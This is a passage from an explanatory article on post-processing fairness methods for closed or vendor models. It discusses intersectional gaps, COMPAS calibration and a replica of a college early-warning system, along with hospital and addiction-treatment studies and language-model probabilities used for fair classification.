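Thresholds equalize rates only between the groups the adjuster chose to compare. The hypothetical lender's equal opportunity rule accepts 70% of repayers in both Group A and Group B, but its acceptance rates for women and men who repay could still differ within each group. The lender can't check this without knowing which repayers are women.

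| | Repayers | Accepted | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A women | 250 | 190 | 76% |
| Group A men | 250 | 160 | 64% |
| Group B women | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Group B men | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The rule still accepts 350 of Group A's 500 repayers and 140 of Group B's 200, which is 70% of each. Among these 700 repayers, it accepts 245 of the 350 women and 245 of the 350 men, also 70%. A lender that checked group and sex separately would find no gap, although a Group B man who would repay is much more likely to get a loan than a Group B woman who would. These numbers are consistent with the lender's sixteen counts, but so are numbers with no difference between men and women within either group.

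Corbett-Davies and colleagues found in 2017 that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, so the score indicated nearly the same risk for both groups. But the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that about 55% of women and 65% of men with that score reoffended. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that checked calibration only by race would miss that COMPAS overstates women's risk.

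Corbett-Davies and Goel also cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial face-analysis programs had trouble identifying the gender of dark-skinned people, especially women. This is probably because popular datasets contained few dark-skinned faces. Even careful studies can leave out combinations of groups. Obermeyer and colleagues excluded patients who reported another race or ethnicity from their white group, and they acknowledge that their approach couldn't examine overlapping racial and ethnic identities.

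The lender could set a separate threshold for each of the four groups in the table, but there would always be more combinations to consider. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, and the lender has only 1,500 records. The 55% estimate for Group B women is based on 100 repayers and already has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The lender therefore has to decide which combinations matter, using knowledge of the people it serves and of past discrimination.

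### Measuring possible unfairness

Hardt and colleagues advise using their criteria to discover and measure possible unfairness. They say that passing or failing equalized odds, or any other oblivious criterion, does not conclusively show whether a decision rule is fair. In their view, resolving such concerns requires people who understand the field to investigate closely, and to examine how the institution defines and records its outcome. For the lender, the original gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' true positive rates is a reason to ask the vendor what the score uses and why it predicts less well for Group B. The answers would help the lender decide whether to move a cut-off, ask for a better score or look for another vendor.

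## Tests on models that users cannot open

Most of the experiments described so far used models that the researchers had trained and could change. In September 2026, McConvey and colleagues published a test of what a college can do when it can't change its model. They built a replica of the college's early warning system, treated it as closed, and tried six ways of adjusting its output.

### A replica of a college's model

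The Ontario college supplied 168,550 records of students entering their first semester, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. The researchers trained models on half the records with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They chose it because the college's own platform had also selected tree-based models. They used a quarter of the records to calibrate the scores and configure the adjustments, and kept the remaining 42,138 for the test. Students counted as successful if they completed their programme within the allowed time, and as unsuccessful if they failed, withdrew or transferred to another institution.

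In this study, a "positive" prediction means that a student is predicted to succeed, and the system flags only students with negative predictions for help from advisers. The true positive rate is therefore the share of successful students whom the system does not flag, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful students whom it does not flag. After a false negative, an adviser spends time on a student who would have succeeded anyway, while after a false positive, no adviser contacts a student who is struggling.

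Under this convention, equal opportunity only gives successful students in each group the same risk of unnecessary attention. A college that mainly wants its help to reach struggling students in each group equally should compare the groups' false positive rates.

Before any adjustment, the calibrated model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. Part of the difference reflects outcomes, since the reported rates imply that about 66% of domestic students and 84% of international students succeeded. But the model also failed to flag 56% of the international students who did not succeed, compared with 44% of the domestic ones. Before the researchers calibrated the scores separately for each group, these figures were 41% and 37%. Calibration widened the gap from 4 points to 12.5, which shows how it can conflict with equal error rates.

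The six adjustments work as follows:

- GetFair looks for a single cut-off for everyone that balances accuracy against equal selection rates.
- Decoupled classifiers recalibrate the score separately in each group.
- The reject-option method changes only decisions near the cut-off. Everyone scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 gets a positive prediction if they belong to the group the method favours, and a negative one otherwise.
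- Modification with bias scores, the method of Chen, Klochkov and Liu, reverses the decisions that do most to widen the gap for the accuracy they add. Here it guesses each student's group from the score alone.
- Bias mitigation post-processing trains a second model on the students' features to estimate how a different group label would change each prediction. It then replaces some predictions in the group it favours.
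- Group quantile thresholds, adapted from a technique called conformal prediction, give each group its own cut-off so that half the group gets a positive prediction.

The table shows the results for domestic and international students, in that order. It lists the reject-option method twice because the researchers reran it with a different rule for choosing which group to favour.

| Adjustment | Flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
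|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24%, 8% | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| GetFair | 21%, 8% | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.56 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24%, 8% | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Reject option, favouring the smaller group | 29%, 8% | 0.88, 0.98 | 0.38, 0.58 |
| Reject option, favouring the group with fewer positive predictions | 21%, 12% | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.50, 0.46 |
| Bias scores | 24%, 9% | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.44, 0.55 |
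| Bias mitigation | 24%, 4% | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.44, 0.77 |
| Group quantile thresholds | 53%, 56% | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.16, 0.09 |

These figures give only a sense of scale, because the researchers had no flag rates or score distributions from the college's real system to compare with the replica's. They also added synthetic records to balance successful and unsuccessful students in the training data. A vendor might not do this, so the adjustments could work less well on a real product.

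### Favouring the wrong group

The reject-option and bias mitigation methods both require a choice of which group to favour. The researchers' versions favoured the smaller group, on the assumption that it was disadvantaged. That group was international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often.

Bias mitigation removed 706 international students from the advisers' list and changed nothing for domestic students. The reported rates imply that about 580 of the 706 did not succeed. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds, and the method changed only international students' predictions every time, so random variation in the second model does not explain the pattern.

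McConvey and colleagues call international students the already-advantaged group because they had a higher rate of positive predictions. That makes sense if a flag is mainly a stigma. If it is mainly an offer of help, international students were worse off to begin with, since the system flagged 44% of those who did not succeed, compared with 56% of domestic students who did not succeed. The two methods made matters worse in either case, because they widened the gap in positive predictions and reduced the share of struggling international students who would get help.

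The researchers then set both methods to favour domestic students, the group with the lower rate of positive predictions. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because the researchers' version could correct only a minority group. The reject-option method narrowed the gap in positive predictions from about 16 points to just under 9, whereas favouring international students had widened it to about 21.

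With this change, the reject-option method does better than the researchers' overall verdict suggests. It amounts to a cut-off of 0.4 for domestic students and 0.6 for international students. This comes close to equalized odds, as the gap in true positive rates falls from 6 points to 1 and the gap in false positive rates from 12.5 points to under 4. The total number of flagged students falls from about 7,400 to 7,100, and accuracy falls by less than half a point. However, the advisers' list would leave out about 500 more struggling domestic students and only about 280 fewer struggling international ones. McConvey and colleagues emphasize this drawback, and they add that a lower rate of positive predictions doesn't prove that a group is disadvantaged.

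### Eighteen successful students

An improved rate can mean little when a group is small. The smallest gender group combines students with non-binary identities, those who declined to answer and those with missing data. It has only 42 students in the test set, 18 of whom succeeded. Group quantile thresholds raised the group's true positive rate from 0.667 to 0.722, or from 12 of the 18 successful students to 13. The 95% confidence interval for the original rate runs from 0.43 to 0.88.

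A group this small can also distort decisions about everyone else. The researchers set the bias-score method to bring the true positive rates of all gender groups within 0.05 of each other. The rates for women and men already differed by only 0.035, so the small group apparently pushed the gap over the limit. The method met the target by changing 4,842 predictions, more than a tenth of the test set. True positive rates rose to at least 0.995 in all three groups, but the false positive rate rose from 0.56 to 0.84 for women and from 0.41 to 0.73 for men. About 3,400 more students who did not succeed would have gone without a call from an adviser, and accuracy fell from 84% to 79%. McConvey and colleagues consider this the clearest case of fairness theatre.

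### Limited places

Group quantile thresholds came closest to equal selection rates, but they flagged about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues consider 8% to 25% realistic for advisers. They based that range on their own calibrated model's flag rates, which they judged colleges could usually handle. In their example of a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, flagging half the students would give each adviser about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term, while flagging 8% to 25% would give each between 16 and 50.

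The thresholds also cut true positive rates by 0.29 to 0.48 in every large group, because many successful students now received a flag. This drop follows from the researchers' choice of a 50% target. The unadjusted model flagged about 18% of students overall, so a college could instead set each group's threshold to flag 18%. This would equalize selection rates without changing the number of students to contact.

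Other criteria can also respect a capacity limit. The number of people an institution accepts is a weighted sum of the groups' true and false positive rates, so a limit adds one linear constraint to Cruz and Hardt's linear program. But the limit changes who bears the burden of equality. The invented lender makes 610 loans with one cut-off and 710 under its best equal opportunity rule. If it has money for only 610 loans, the common true positive rate falls from 0.70 to 0.62.

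| Rule | Loans in Group A | Loans in Group B | True positive rate, A and B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 450 | 160 | 0.70, 0.50 | 410 |
| Equal opportunity, no limit | 450 | 260 | 0.70, 0.70 | 430 |
| Equal opportunity, at most 610 loans | 390 | 220 | 0.62, 0.62 | 442 |

Every additional loan to Group B now replaces one to Group A. Similarly, a college can give one group more advising hours only by taking them from another group or adding advisers.

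### What the college study didn't test

None of the six methods searches for the group-specific thresholds that satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds with the fewest mistakes, as Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. GetFair uses one cut-off for everyone, the reject-option method changes a fixed range of scores, and the quantile method fixes the selection rate in advance. The researchers wrote their own versions of all six methods and simplified or adapted several.

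The 2016 search couldn't have favoured a group just because it was small. It calculates each group's error rates from the records and doesn't require anyone to specify which group is disadvantaged. The study is therefore good evidence that a college should check whether an adjustment raises or lowers each group's error rates before using it, but it doesn't show that well-chosen thresholds fail. The limits on advisers' time, the tiny gender group and the crude definition of success would cause problems for any method.

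The researchers had planned to test a seventh method, xOrder, but it handles only two groups at a time. They estimated that even with two groups, domestic and international students, it would take months of computation and more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

### Hospitals and clinics

Some hospitals set thresholds on a vendor's score. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023) examines a score that warns of death or a need for more intensive care. The vendor lets each hospital choose a medium-risk and a high-risk cut-off. The study set the medium cut-off to catch half of the patients who deteriorated, and the high one so that one alert in ten was correct. These targets balance missed cases against staff workload but don't require equal error rates across groups.

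Two studies of health records used a threshold optimizer for fairness, but on models that the researchers had trained themselves. Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, used 62,243 hospital admissions of 9,618 patients in Wales. They trained separate models for men and women to predict from the first 24 hours of data whether a patient would stay at least four days. The optimizer then set thresholds for each ethnic group to equalize the false negative rate, the share of long stays that the model missed.

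The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of short stays predicted correctly.

| Measure | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 13.8 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 9.5 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 16.7 |

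The gap that the optimizer was supposed to close grew slightly for men and shrank for women. The gap in false positive rates shrank by 7.4 points for men but grew by 9.8 points for women. Abakasanga and colleagues also retrained the model with a fairness constraint, which reduced the false negative gap for men by 9 points, but they still judged the optimizer more effective overall.

Small numbers make any such ranking doubtful. About 80% of admissions were of white patients, and only about 45 were of Black women and 57 of women in the "Other" category. The model's false negative rate for the last group was 11.1% before adjustment, which probably means one missed stay out of nine. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022) found a similar problem when predicting deaths in hospital. Separate thresholds made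 little difference for large groups, and results got worse for small ones such as patients under 30, probably because thresholds chosen on a few patients didn't suit new patients.

The method closed gaps much more reliably with more data. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used 366,825 records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. They trained four types of model to predict which patients would drop out early. A false positive here is a patient who was predicted to drop out early but did not.

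All four models made this mistake far more often for Black patients than for white patients. The next table shows the difference in percentage points, before and after the researchers set a separate threshold for each group. The last column is for models trained on reweighted data, in which rarer-than-expected combinations of race and outcome counted for more.

| Model | Original gap | Group thresholds | Reweighted training data |
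|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 26.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 19.9 | 4.3 |

Thresholds worked better than reweighting for every model except the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for changing the threshold to have much effect. This explanation is incomplete, because a threshold depends on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. The network's scores may also have behaved differently in the test data than in the data used to set the thresholds.

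The researchers also predicted who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. For three models, thresholds reduced the racial gap in false positive rates from 13–15 points to 1.3 or less, but the gap for the neural network was still 14.9 points.

Smaller gaps didn't always mean fewer errors. The thresholds usually lowered the false positive rate for Black patients and raised it for white patients, and sometimes raised it for both. Here, a higher rate means more follow-up for patients who didn't need it, which may be tolerable if the clinic has the staff. The models were also weak, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.66 and 0.69 for early dropout, and changing the thresholds can't improve that.

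### Language models behind an interface

In August 2025 Xian and colleagues tested their method on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three open models. They phrased the prediction as a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person described earns more than $50,000 a year. The interface returns the logarithm of the probability of each answer option. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.20 and 0.60, with the rest going to other words, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a 25% chance of the higher income.

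The method is meant for decisions where the user doesn't know the person's group. After the income question, it therefore prompts the model for the person's likely sex, first assuming they earn more than $50,000 and then assuming they don't. If the model gives a 30% chance that a high earner with this description is a woman, the probability that the person is a woman with the higher income is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The same calculation gives a probability for each of the four combinations of sex and income.

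The researchers correct these numbers with a simple statistical model fitted to people whose sex and income they know. They then use the corrected numbers to train a small classifier that meets the chosen fairness criterion. An interface that hides probabilities makes this harder, but a user can still send the model the same question many times and count the answers, or prompt it for a confidence rating.

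Xian and colleagues tested their method on five datasets: two on income, the COMPAS records, biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. They compared it with a classifier that ignored fairness. On the income and COMPAS data, they also trained fair classifiers directly on the original features. For the open models, they trained other fair classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent text. They measured how much accuracy each approach kept as the permitted gap between groups shrank.

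Their method generally offered a better trade-off than the classifier that ignored fairness, for both GPT-4o and the open models. It also did better than training on embeddings, and sometimes than training on the original features. Its main advantage is that it needs few examples. On one of the income datasets, it did best with fewer than 1,000 training examples, because a classifier can learn from four numbers more easily than from 97 features or an embedding of 4,096 numbers. With more examples, the original features overtook it, and with many more, the embeddings did best. A user of a closed model who has thousands of past cases may therefore do better by training an ordinary model on them.

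Leaving out the questions about group usually made the results worse. The COMPAS data were an exception, probably because the language model was poor at guessing race. A classifier using its answers had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The biographies were also an exception, because a person's predicted occupation already revealed a lot about their sex.

More capable models tended to get better results, and GPT-4o is several generations old, so current models may do better. But the tests don't show how well group-specific thresholds would work on a language model's scores, because the classifier relies on the model's guess about each person's group. A lender that asked a language model to guess applicants' race would also face the legal objections to proxies.

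### Access, capacity and effects on people

The studies differ in how closely they match the position of someone who buys a score.

| Study | Model | What the adjustment used | Limit on how many people to select | Effects after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McConvey and colleagues | Replica treated as closed | Scores, groups and outcomes; student features for one method | 8% to 25% flagged | Not measured |
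| Abakasanga and colleagues | Researchers' own | Scores, ethnic groups and outcomes | None | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Researchers' own | Scores, groups and outcomes | None | Not measured |
| Xian and colleagues | One closed and three open language models | Answer probabilities, with known groups and outcomes for training | None | Not measured |

The Welsh and American health researchers could see inside their models, but the threshold optimizer didn't use that access. Their results therefore apply to a hospital that has only scores, groups and outcomes, if the vendor's score behaves like theirs. The results are less informative about whether staff could act on the predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that clinics that treat addiction often can't offer intensive follow-up to everyone, but the thresholds in their study could flag any number of patients.

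All four studies used past records, so none could show whether anyone was better off. The college had run support programmes for years, and its records don't show which students took part, so some of the recorded successes may be due to that help. McConvey and colleagues cite earlier research that found little evidence that acting on such predictions reduces dropout. If a call from an adviser doesn't help a struggling student stay, sharing the calls equally between groups won't help these students stay either.
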